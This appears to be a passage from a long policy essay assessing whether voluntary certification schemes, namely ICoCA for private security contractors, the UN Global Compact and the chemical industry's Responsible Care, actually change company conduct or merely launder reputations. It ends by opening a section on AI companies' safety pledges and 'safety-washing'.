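Kimberley certificates and ITSCI tags accompany goods, while the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) vouches for private security companies, mainly to the governments and businesses that hire them. These companies guard mines, pipelines, embassies and aid sites, often where the police are weak. Clients can question a contractor in ways that a shopper can't question a jeweller, so they should find it easier to avoid giving unearned credit.

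### From Nisour Square to Geneva

In 2007 guards from the American contractor Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The occupation authority had given US contractors immunity in Iraq (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, *Certifying Private Security Companies*, 2019). Security Buyer's *Big Interview* with ICoCA's director, Jamie Williamson, describes the killings as a turning point, although Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already begun talks about armed contractors. Those talks led to the Montreux Document in September 2008. It sets out how existing international law applies to military and security companies in armed conflict and recommends good practices to governments, but it is not binding and creates no new duties. In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, promising to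 respect human rights, to vet and train their guards, and to use force only to defend themselves or others. In 2013 governments, companies and civil society groups founded ICoCA in Geneva to oversee the Code, and each group has four of the twelve board seats.

By then 708 companies had signed the Code. *A step too far*, by Kinsey and Mayer, puts ICoCA's membership at 115 companies at its height and 66 in December 2021, plus 32 affiliates. Mergers and closures probably explain part of the gap, but most companies that signed the Code did not go on to accept ICoCA's supervision.

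The number of companies has since recovered. ICoCA (2025) counted 177 at the end of October 2025 in its latest annual report. By April 2026 there were 189, according to its board minutes (ICoCA, 2026).

### What each status proves

A security company can join ICoCA at three levels, so a client who hears only that a contractor "is with ICoCA" does not know the contractor's level.

| Status | What supports it | Companies, end of October 2025 |
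|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | ICoCA's checks on the application | 70 |
| Transitional member | ICoCA's review of written policies, and a promise to get certified by a deadline | 22 |
| Certified member | An outside audit and ICoCA's own review | 85 |

Affiliates hold their status without an outside audit. Some remain affiliates because they can't afford or manage an audit, and others because their clients don't ask for one. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that many companies join at this level as their first standard of any kind and move up later. The baseline argument is most convincing for small local firms that might otherwise have no standard.

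Transitional membership is a little stronger. ICoCA (2024) issued a certificate to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, based on a successful review of its policies and procedures and its commitment to become certified before the end of 2026, which gave it 28 months. The certificate is evidence that the company has written suitable rules, but not that its guards follow them.

To become certified, a company first hires a certification body, a commercial auditor that checks the company against one of three standards: PSC.1, an American standard for security on land; ISO 18788, its international counterpart; or ISO 28007, for armed guards on ships. Audits to the two land standards include field visits. The company then sends ICoCA the certificate, the audit results, any plan for correcting faults, and information on how it assesses human rights risks. When MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt wrote,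 ICoCA accepted the certificate largely at face value and examined only the points where the Code required more than the standard.

After certification, companies report on themselves regularly, and ICoCA monitors them and handles complaints. Just under half of its companies were certified at the end of October 2025, and just over half were by April 2026.

Even for full certification, a company may limit its outside audit to certain operations, programmes or countries. Under the auditing rules in force since 2015, a certification body has to disclose those limits only when someone asks. A firm whose auditor had checked only its work in Iraq could therefore show its certificate to a client in Nigeria, who might never ask what it covered.

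### Whether an auditor would find abuse

PSC.1 and ISO 18788 are management standards, like ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. The auditor checks whether the company assesses risks, vets and trains its guards, records incidents and accepts complaints, but does not count how many people the guards have hurt.

This approach makes sense because it can reveal abuse at sites the auditor never visits. Suppose a company guards 40 sites, and its guards regularly beat trespassers at two of them. An auditor who visits three sites at random has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one of those two, and the guards can behave well for a day. But if people near every site can complain, and head office keeps an honest record, the auditor can learn about all 40 sites from the files. The method fails if those people have no way to complain.

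MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt found this weakness in several companies. From February to September 2018, they monitored the websites of the 16 companies ICoCA had certified by then, looking for the human rights information that the standards require companies to publish. No company published all of it, and one published none. Two offered outsiders no accessible way to complain. Seven provided a channel but didn't explain details such as who would hear a complaint or how long it would take, and five had designed theirs mainly for employees reporting wrongdoing. Some obstacles were basic, such as forms available only in English or a rule that complaints had to be sent in writing to a head office in another country. One link to a complaints page stayed broken for at least eight months.

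Since an earlier check, some companies had taken down their published human rights policies, certificates or statements of commitment. This counts against the hope, common among supporters of codes, that companies which adopt a norm will gradually come to take it for granted.

A company's website is a poor guide to how its guards behave, since a company can employ violent or careful guards whatever policies it publishes. But the study is good evidence about the auditors, who had passed companies that fell short on requirements anyone could check online. Some information may have disappeared after an audit, but regular follow-up audits should have caught that. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt reasonably doubt that these auditors would notice failures a company was trying to hide.

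They blame the auditors' incentives as well as their lack of skill. Certification bodies sell audits in a small market and want to keep their clients. Both sides treat the contract as confidential, so outsiders cannot see the methods or, usually, the results. Few auditors had a background in human rights, and companies often misunderstood whom the standards were meant to protect. In a survey by MacLeod, some companies listed their own employees as "external stakeholders", a category that should include people who live near a guarded site.

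ICoCA could have acted as a check on the auditors, but some of its own members discouraged it. Companies and governments spent nearly two years negotiating how the association would fit with the audit standards, and pressed it not to "duplicate" the auditors' work. Business interests had dominated the committees that wrote the standards. Some industry representatives admitted in interviews that ICoCA's mixed membership gave legitimacy to standards that might otherwise look like the industry's own work. This is close to the charge of reputation laundering, because the standards gained legitimacy from the civil society groups in ICoCA.

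MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt are critics who helped draft the Code and both land standards. They accept that companies' understanding of human rights has improved in some ways, and they want to repair certification, mainly with better training for auditors, more openness and stronger powers for ICoCA.

Some of this may have changed since 2018, when only three accredited certification bodies audited to these standards. ICoCA now accepts about a dozen. It reports that it investigates these bodies thoroughly and enforces minimum requirements, which would answer part of the criticism. But with more auditors to choose from, a company can also look for a lenient one, as coltan exporters in Rwanda could move from ITSCI to a rival.

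ICoCA's own monitoring is limited by money. In 2024 it spent about 2 million Swiss francs and employed no more than ten full-time staff on average. It spent 77,447 francs on travel for all purposes, about 730 francs for each of the 106 territories where its companies work. Most of what it knows about guards' behaviour must therefore come from the companies themselves, from local groups and from people who complain.

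### Complaints and penalties

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Code can complain to ICoCA. According to MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, ICoCA's board may suspend a member that has violated the Code and fails to correct the problem or cooperate in good faith. A company that breaks the Code but cooperates can therefore remain a member. This gives companies a reason to fix problems, but victims may consider the penalty too weak.

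In the year to October 2025, ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies. It received another nine against other kinds of organisation and did not accept them. It also reported seven active compliance concerns and no terminated memberships. The annual report gives no figure for suspensions, and it does not name the companies involved, describe the complaints or explain how any of them ended. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt wrote that, as of their article, ICoCA had never suspended a company for failing to comply with the Code.

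Nine complaints about 177 companies is very few. The guards may behave well, or people who live near remote mines may never have heard of ICoCA, which is based in Geneva. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt's findings make the second explanation plausible, because someone who can't find a company's own complaints form is unlikely to find ICoCA's.

ICoCA publishes far less about problems than ITSCI does, so its critics have less evidence to cite. The minutes of its November 2025 board meeting (ICoCA 2026) mention no complaint or sanction against any company, though a separate compliance committee may have discussed some. An agreement with the Swiss government protects the confidentiality of ICoCA's documents, and the association says this strengthens its independence. Confidentiality can protect a guard or villager who reports a company for violence, but ICoCA could still publish the type and outcome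 of each complaint without identifying anyone, and could name the companies it suspends.

ICoCA tells the public far more about its members' good conduct than about their failures. By April 2026 it had prepared more than ten case studies of good practice through its Responsible Security Awards, and it was seeking sponsors at about £20,000 for each in-depth study. This imbalance will last until ICoCA reports more widely on monitoring and complaints, which it has listed among its priorities.

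### A certified company at North Mara

ICoCA has given a fuller account of one serious accusation, about Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, issued a joint letter alleging human rights violations at the mine and referring to the ICoCA-certified company that held the security contract. In December 2024, ICoCA visited the mine for what it calls its first field-based review. Before and during the visit, it consulted guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and local community representatives.

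ICoCA found no credible evidence that the company had taken part in human rights abuses, and concluded that its work at the mine did not violate the Code. That may well be right, and the review was much more thorough than a check of documents. But ICoCA examined only the private security arrangements and how they fitted into Barrick's wider approach, and did not investigate the police. If police officers had committed the abuses, ICoCA could have cleared the guards correctly while people near the mine were no safer. Guards may also detain a trespasser politely and then hand them over to violent officers. The published account does not cover what a certified company should do in that situation, which is one of the most important questions at such a mine.

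ICoCA gave the security company and Barrick a detailed report with recommendations. The public account is about a page long and leaves out the security company's name, the recommendations and which allegations ICoCA tested. According to the account, Barrick's community work and its use of a professional security company seem to be helping relations with local people. ICoCA has agreed to return and document the steps that the mine is taking.

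Critics have an obvious reason for suspicion because the certified company pays fees to the association that cleared it. But governments gave the association more than companies did in 2024, about 943,000 francs compared with 682,000 francs in company fees, and civil society groups hold a third of the board seats. Publishing the full report, with witnesses' names removed, would do more to answer the suspicion than citing the accounts.

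### Guards at Gaza's aid sites

American contractors faced graver accusations in Gaza in 2025. The Intercept (2025) reported that UG Solutions provided armed guards, many of them US special forces veterans, at four aid sites run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Two UG Solutions contractors told the Associated Press that guards used bullets, stun grenades and pepper spray at nearly every distribution, even when there was no threat. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which carried the report, quoted the foundation's reply that people with a "vested interest" wanted it to fail and that its team were experienced professionals. Human Rights Watch (2025) focused on killings by Israeli forces around the sites, and sent its findings and questions to UG Solutions and another contractor, Safe Reach Solutions.

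It is unconfirmed whether either contractor belonged to ICoCA, so the case is not evidence about how its members behave. It does show how much depends on a company's decision to join. If a member's guard shoots at a crowd, the victims can complain to ICoCA, which can investigate and threaten the company's membership. ICoCA has no membership to withdraw from a company that never joined, so the victims have to rely on courts, the client, or the governments that hired the company or let it in. In October 2025, after the ceasefire, UG Solutions said it would keep working in the region.

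### What membership is worth

A company gains contracts by joining ICoCA. The association's *Private Security Companies*, written for prospective members, calls certification "the gold standard in private security". It says that governments require certification, membership or affiliation when they invite bids, and that joining "opens up these business opportunities".

The promise seems accurate. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements were the main cause of its growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia. Swiss embassies ask for certification in their contracts. ICoCA's *Certification* lists Philip Morris International, Syngenta, ABN Amro and the Swiss, British and American governments among the clients that require or prefer membership or certification. Every security company on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline has to belong to ICoCA.

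There is nothing wrong with selling a standard this way. Potoski and Prakash's theory of green clubs would predict this bargain, and without it ICoCA would have little influence over companies in Iraq or Somalia.

ICoCA offers clients more assurance than its checks support. It tells them that certification provides assurance that a company's "procedures and practices comply" with the Code. Another version of ICoCA's *Certification* promises "the maximum assurance their security provider is operating responsibly". Auditors see a good deal of a company's procedures but much less of its practices. Clients who accept affiliation have even less evidence, because an affiliate can meet the bidding requirement without any outside audit. A careful client could ask which level a contractor has reached, what its certificate covers and what the auditor found, but a client that only wants to meet a tender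 requirement has no reason to ask.

Subcontracting widens the gap, because a certified company can win a contract and pass the guarding to a smaller firm that no auditor has visited. In April 2026 ICoCA's staff listed stronger oversight of these arrangements among their priorities. UG Solutions, for example, was a subcontractor in Gaza.

Clients of security companies, including some with reputations to protect, can also gain credit from ICoCA. ICoCA had 82 observers in 2025, including a growing number of multinational companies that hire guards. Observers must have shown support for the Code, but ICoCA has no formal requirement about their past conduct. In 2026, some board members raised concerns about a client that had applied to become an observer, and the board agreed to develop clearer rules. Staff suggested asking applicants for stronger evidence of commitment, such as a reference to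 ICoCA in their procurement documents.

TotalEnergies, an oil company involved in the pipeline, invited ICoCA to make a field visit in Uganda, which staff said would not have happened several years earlier. ICoCA went in March 2026 with a film crew to document how the company's membership requirement was "driving up security standards". At the next board meeting, someone suggested encouraging TotalEnergies to mention ICoCA in its reports on responsible business. The requirement may have raised standards, and ICoCA needs large clients on its side. But a promotional film is weak evidence of improvement, because its makers had settled on the conclusion before they arrived.

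### Making armed contractors respectable

A deeper objection, which would remain even if every member obeyed the Code, is that negotiating how contractors should behave settles the question of whether governments should hire them at all. Krahmann's *From 'Mercenaries' to 'Private Security Contractors'* (2012) traces how international legal language, which once condemned people who fought abroad for money, came to accept armed contractors who do some of the same work. Leander's *What Do Codes of Conduct Do?* (2012) argues that codes for military markets regulate companies but also strengthen the authority of military professionals over how societies use force.

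On this view, the whole industry gets credit it hasn't earned. Better audits can't remove that credit, and might increase it by making armed contractors look more trustworthy. The objection is hard to test. Governments didn't need a code to start hiring contractors, since the United States and its allies were already using them heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan before the Montreux Document or the Code existed. But a code may make it easier for governments to keep hiring them, and for cautious clients such as banks or aid agencies to start.

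Kinsey and Mayer, who do not oppose the industry, make a narrower version of the argument. Kinsey is a defence scholar at King's College London and Mayer is a retired US Army colonel. They object to a December 2021 vote that widened the Code's definition of security services. The original definition covered guarding people and property, and any other work for which staff had to carry or operate a weapon. It applied only where the rule of law had largely broken down.

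The new definition adds running prisons, helping to run prisoner-of-war camps, searching and detaining people, managing crowds, and operating and maintaining weapons systems. It also adds training, intelligence and logistical support for armed forces. Some additions are much milder, such as guard dogs and recruiting security staff. The Code now applies wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses, violations of international law or harm to civilians.

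Kinsey and Mayer think this gives a small association too much to cover, since it has to apply the same principles to dog handlers and to operators of armed drones. More seriously, they argue that the Code contradicts itself. It allows guards to use force only in self-defence or to defend others, but operating weapons systems for an army can mean attacking. An ICoCA member that did this could present itself as a responsible participant in a war. They also point to a financial motive, because ICoCA's director at the time had said that the change was partly meant to attract more members and therefore more revenue.

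The contradiction is real, and an association funded partly by fees does have an interest in a broad definition. But leaving dangerous work out of a code doesn't stop companies from doing it. The Montreux Document, which inspired the Code, already covered detention, weapons systems and the training of local forces, as Kinsey and Mayer acknowledge. The Code has therefore moved closer to the Document in the services it covers, although its wider geographical reach moves it further from the Document. A prisoner in a privately run camp is better off if the guards' employer has promised to follow rules and someone will hear a complaint. ICoCA could keep that benefit and remove much of the danger by stating plainly that no member may take part in attacks.

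The audits may not cover everything the definition now includes. ICoCA recognises the same three standards today as it did in 2018 (PSC.1, ISO 18788 and ISO 28007), and their titles refer to private security operations and to armed guards on ships. If a certified company also runs a detention camp or maintains an army's weapons, a client should find out whether any auditor has examined that work.

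Some of Kinsey and Mayer's other criticisms are now out of date. They complained that ICoCA had stopped growing, that no developing country's government belonged and that none of Yemen's security companies had joined. The number of companies has almost doubled since December 2021, when it was 98, and at least one Yemeni company joined in 2025. The governments of Uruguay, Belize and Panama have also joined, bringing the number of government members to ten. That is still few compared with the 58 governments that endorsed the Montreux Document, and ICoCA's staff admit that years of trying to recruit more have had limited results.

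### What ICoCA adds

ICoCA can reply that it gives people a standard to hold armed companies to. Before 2010 no international text dealt specifically with these companies' responsibilities. A company can now be in breach of a written promise on force, detention, torture, sexual abuse or forced labour, even where local courts barely function. The promise is more useful when a client has written it into a contract, because the client can then dismiss a company that breaks it.

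In November 2024 the association also worked with Uganda's security industry association to train more than 70 company leaders. This matters in Uganda because guards there may carry lethal weapons and the country sends more security staff abroad than any other, according to ICoCA's staff. In Ghana, the police directorate that regulates security companies drafted a national code of conduct after a workshop ICoCA helped organise, and ICoCA commented on the draft. ICoCA reports who attended and what they discussed, but not whether guards used less force afterwards.

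ICoCA's research on guards' working conditions is harder to dismiss as public relations, because the findings reflect badly on the industry. ICoCA has surveyed guards in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa, and reports low pay, long hours and little social protection. It argues that bad conditions also make guards more likely to abuse others, which is plausible if they are exhausted and armed. A Ugandan civil society group used the findings in a national campaign that included a televised debate with the head of the industry association and a government labour official. But the surveys describe national workforces rather than ICoCA's members in particular, so they do little to embarrass members.

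ICoCA has also begun to help people take companies to court. In 2025 it launched the Corporate Accountability Initiative, partly funded by the European Union, with TRIAL International, which pursues international crimes, and local groups in six countries. The local groups learn to document abuses linked to companies' use of private security, bring legal cases and press for stronger regulation. This counts against the fear that a voluntary scheme will always weaken the demand for law. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt had warned that governments could come to treat certification as a substitute for their own oversight, and that danger remains wherever officials check only for a certificate.

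Without ICoCA, clients could still have demanded outside audits. In 2018 one industry group counted 40 companies certified to PSC.1 and 27 to ISO 18788, with some overlap, while ICoCA had certified 16. The fair comparison is therefore between ICoCA and commercial audits run by and for the industry. ICoCA adds a complaints route, a review against the full Code and seats for civil society groups. The value of these advantages depends heavily on how ICoCA handles the complaints it keeps confidential.

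### Members and everyone else

Researchers have tested whether membership changes conduct by comparing members of the UN Global Compact and Responsible Care with similar companies that stayed out. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt compare certified companies with the requirements of the standards rather than with companies outside ICoCA. Their closest evidence comes from MacLeod's earlier survey, in which half of the uncertified companies that replied left local communities out when they listed the outsiders their work might affect. Awareness was better, though still patchy, among certified companies. This is evidence about managers' knowledge, not guards' conduct. The difference could also be a selection effect, since companies that already understood human rights may have found certification easier.

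Complaints can't settle the matter either, because nobody keeps a comparable count of complaints against non-members. A member might receive more complaints than a worse company outside ICoCA because people have somewhere to send them.

Tender rules could provide a better test. When a large client starts to require ICoCA membership, many of its contractors have to join at about the same time, whether or not they were already well run. Researchers could compare injuries, shootings and complaints before and after the change, both at the client's sites and at similar sites whose owners made no such demand. They would need to include incidents involving subcontractors' guards, in case the worst work had moved to firms outside the scheme. Oil and mining companies already hold many of these records, and ICoCA could ask for them as a condition of observer status.

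## The UN Global Compact and Responsible Care

The most direct test of the laundering charge is to compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Neither the UN Global Compact nor the American chemical industry's Responsible Care did well on this test in its early form. The evidence that membership failed to improve companies is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

### What members promise

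The UN launched the Global Compact in July 2000. Members commit to ten principles, drawn from international agreements, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, describe few other requirements. To join, a company's chief executive wrote a letter of support. The company then had to report on its progress each year, but nobody verified the reports. Outsiders could complain about "systematic and egregious abuses", but the Compact's website listed neither the complaints nor their outcomes.

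The Compact's founders wanted it this way. John Ruggie, its main intellectual architect, described it as a forum where companies would learn from one another and good practices would drive out bad ones. The Compact's head, Georg Kell, similarly told Deen (2010), in *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*, that it did not make judgments and kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve.

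The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

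The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much pollution they had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

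Chemical executives run the association behind Responsible Care, and neither governments nor campaign groups share control, so it is not a hybrid scheme. It shows what happens when an industry sets and checks its own standard. A scheme with critics on its board might do better, but outside partners don't guarantee strictness. The UN sponsors the Global Compact, and unions and campaign groups take part in its discussions, yet it required less of its members than Responsible Care did.

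### Under the UN's flag

Critics soon accused the Compact's members of bluewashing, or using a connection with the UN to improve their image. Sheldon Rampton traces the word to a New York Times description of corporations wrapping themselves in the UN's blue flag without having to do anything new.

Some early studies found more favorable results. Bernhagen and Mitchell studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that Compact members were more likely to have human rights policies. But having a policy doesn't show that a company follows it, and companies that already had such policies may have been more willing to join.

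Berliner and Prakash tried to address both problems. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010 using the KLD ratings, a widely used database of companies' social and environmental records. Only 42 of the companies had joined the Compact by the end of 2009, so the results depend heavily on a few large firms. However, the United States had an active local network of members, which supporters of the Compact consider essential to learning.

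The ratings record "strengths" and "concerns". A strength is usually a policy or programme, such as recycling or a written commitment to human rights. A company could earn a clean energy strength by acknowledging that climate change affected its operations. Concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major controversies over labour in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as inexpensive and superficial, and the removal of concerns as expensive. Earlier research on the environmental ratings supports their view, since concerns were associated with a company's actual pollution and strengths were not.

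Future members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies, so simply comparing members with non-members would have attributed existing problems to the Compact. Berliner and Prakash instead compared the change in each member's ratings after joining with the change at non-members over the same years. Joining was associated with about 1.1 extra strengths and half an extra concern.

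This method removes lasting differences between companies, but members' conduct might have changed differently from non-members' even if they hadn't joined. Berliner and Prakash therefore also matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and in one version required them to be in the same sector. In another test, they predicted membership from how many other companies in the sector had joined, in the United States and seven other countries. Companies tend to copy their peers, so this should isolate a reason for joining that is unrelated to a company's own conduct.

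The table gives the estimated effect of joining in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies' ratings typically differ.

| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| With all non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| With non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| With similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Using membership predicted from peers | +5.08 | +3.53 |

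Closer matching halves the estimated effect on concerns, which suggests that part of the first estimate came from comparing unlike companies. The estimates in the last row are suspect because they are so much larger than the rest. If campaigners target a whole sector, its companies may join the Compact and accumulate concerns at the same time, even if membership has no effect.

Ratings also depend on how closely people scrutinise a company. A company that advertises its UN membership may attract critics, and a labour controversy counts as a concern only once somebody has raised it. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members' strengths received more scrutiny than those of other companies, but members' concerns did not. The rise in concerns remained in this test, though only at a looser threshold for statistical significance.

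Concerns did not fall in any of the study's models. The study is good evidence that the Compact did not improve the conduct of its large American members, and weaker evidence that it made their conduct worse. It also rules out the most charitable explanation of a good reputation, that the scheme merely identified companies that already behaved well, because members had more problems than other companies when they joined. They added policies afterwards, but their problems did not decrease.

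The study does not measure how much credit the companies received, so it supports only half of the bluewashing charge. Berliner and Prakash recommend a "more nuanced approach" and see the Compact as a first attempt on which the UN could build a stronger programme.

### Expelled for silence

The Compact does expel companies, but for failing to report rather than for misconduct. At first it removed a company after four years without a report. In 2009 it cut this to two years, and it later expelled more companies. It eventually expelled four of the 42 members in Berliner and Prakash's sample for not reporting.

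The reporting requirement makes the membership list slightly more meaningful, because it removes companies that signed a letter and then did nothing. But membership depends on filing on time rather than on conduct, so a company with a terrible record can stay. The reports were also poor evidence of conduct. The Compact's own review for 2008 cited a survey of 40 large companies, which found that their reports focused more on commitments and management systems than on performance.

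An article quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations Global Compact* defends the low bar by arguing that a company that makes a written commitment exposes itself to scrutiny. This is plausible, and Kell's warning that bluewashing had become risky rests on the same idea. The risk would have been greater if the Compact had published complaints next to the names of the companies involved.

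### Whether chemical plants got cleaner

Researchers can measure the conduct of chemical companies more directly, because American law has required large plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. King and Lenox used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far the reported figure was above or below the prediction.

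Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known. They also polluted more than similar companies and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. This pattern would fit if weak companies joined to disguise their records, but it would also fit if the dirtiest companies joined because they had the most to learn from others.

Between 1990 and 1996, Responsible Care members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for everything about a company that stays the same over time. That stricter test had little data to draw on, because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and the number of members in the sample grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the scheme did harm, but are more confident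 that it did no good.

However, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed by directing public attention to the companies outside it.

If they are right, comparing members with non-members can make a useful scheme look useless. The scheme would have pushed non-members to improve too, while members got the credit. But the figures don't separate this effect from that of other pressures on the industry. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that chemical companies had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

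Members did receive credit. In the same article, the industry's representative responded to the research by pointing out that the UN's 2002 Johannesburg summit had just recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. The best available study at the time had found no sign that members were cutting pollution faster than non-members, so the recognition was undeserved to the extent that it was for reducing pollution.

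### Separating the scheme from its members

Differences in which companies chose to join could bias King and Lenox's comparison in either direction. The scheme would look worse than it is if companies joined because they needed help cutting pollution, and better than it is if they joined to gain recognition for cuts they were going to make anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

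Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, but its pollution comes from individual plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it may become more likely to join Responsible Care, and membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana. People in New Jersey have no direct influence on the Louisiana plant, so if its emissions change after their pressure leads Dow to join, membership is the likely cause.

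Many companies own only one plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also predicted membership from whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

A study of Responsible Care found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel between three and four years of progress.

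That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and looked mainly at air pollution per employee. Without correction for selection, members' plants appeared about 20% dirtier. With the correction, the difference fell to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that joined.

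In the earlier version, the main estimate of the change in pollution intensity had a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, although some variants gave a clear increase of 7% to 9%. The published version estimates a 15.1% increase, which is outside that range. Different data and models can explain the gap, but an estimate that changes this much between versions is too uncertain to quote as a measurement.

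The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. This is debatable, since engineers in the same company share what they learn. Statistical checks gave no reason to reject the assumption, but they can't prove it.

Neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average. The earlier version attributed a clear reduction to the scheme at only about 1% of members' plants. It also found that the scheme had a better effect at dirtier plants than at cleaner ones, which gives the baseline argument a little support.

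The scheme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They also corrected for which companies joined, and concluded that membership improved safety. One possible reason is that a serious accident makes the news and damages every chemical company, as Bhopal did, while routine emissions mostly harm people near the plant. King and Lenox had argued that Responsible Care existed to protect the industry's shared reputation rather than the air or water. If so, members would have more reason to help one another prevent explosions than to cut everyday pollution.

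### After the auditors arrived

The association began to overhaul Responsible Care in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared members' plants with other American chemical plants before and after the change, and allowed for selection in much the same way as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. According to Berliner and Prakash, the three found that members began to pollute less than non-members once outsiders were checking them.

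This is some of the best evidence that audits matter, because it concerns the same scheme in the same industry. But certification was not the only change. The industry's representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, so some of the improvement may have come from better rules rather than the auditors.

The change also shows how criticism can improve a scheme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly cite this as a case of critics holding an industry to its word. But the critics could do so only because a law had forced chemical plants to publish their emissions. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs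 would be almost impossible in many other industries.

Research on ISO 14001, which makes similar demands but has always required an outside audit, also suggests that voluntary schemes can change conduct if somebody checks. Potoski and Prakash found that joining improved American plants' compliance with the law, after accounting for each plant's earlier record and the possibility that better plants were more likely to join. Their result is the main counterevidence to the studies of Responsible Care and the Compact.

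But audits don't always work. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of British sites that found no improvement in compliance after ISO 14001 certification, and two American studies with conflicting results on whether certification reduced pollution.

King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Their example is the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Other industries would find this hard to copy, because most have more companies and a weaker regulator. Still, the example is a reason to expect more from schemes in which a government takes an active part than from schemes it only endorses.

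### Whether voluntary programmes weaken support for law

A scheme may change what people ask of governments even if it changes nothing inside companies. This effect is hard to measure with observational data. Industries often start voluntary programmes when they expect regulation, so it is hard to tell how much a programme affected whether strict laws followed. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who hears about a programme.

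Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter environmental rules. They studied several issues and recruited activists with help from Audubon, a conservation group. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they care more about the subject than most voters and should be harder to satisfy. It also suggests that a company could weaken the demand for regulation without lobbying.

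Scheme designers therefore face a trade-off. A low entry barrier like the Compact's attracts more members, including those with the most to improve, but it also moves the scheme closer to full participation, which reduces support for a law the most. A demanding scheme will probably leave some companies outside, so voters can still see a reason to regulate them.

These experiments concerned environmental rules, and people may react differently to promises about a technology they know less well. Researchers could run a comparable test for AI by showing a company's safety pledge to some voters but not others, then asking both groups whether they want binding rules. They should also vary how many of the leading companies voters are told have signed.

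Less support for legislation isn't always harmful, but *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) notes that any benefit depends on companies making a genuine effort. Voters can't easily judge whether companies are doing so. Researchers needed years of emissions data from thousands of plants to find that Responsible Care's early members were not cutting pollution faster than their competitors, and by then the scheme had been running for a decade.

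## AI companies' pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made a set of safety promises at the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made another set at a summit in Seoul. Both pledges resemble the early UN Global Compact, because a company could join with a public statement and nobody was responsible for checking what it did next. Critics who think such promises earn companies too much credit call them safety-washing.

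### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, which also reduced the hotels' laundry costs. By the late 2010s, critics of technology companies were using the term "ethics-washing". In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later. DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* reports Ben Wagner's worry that companies were using talk of ethics to get around regulation. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns against dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. According to *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026), most people now know the term "ethics-washing".

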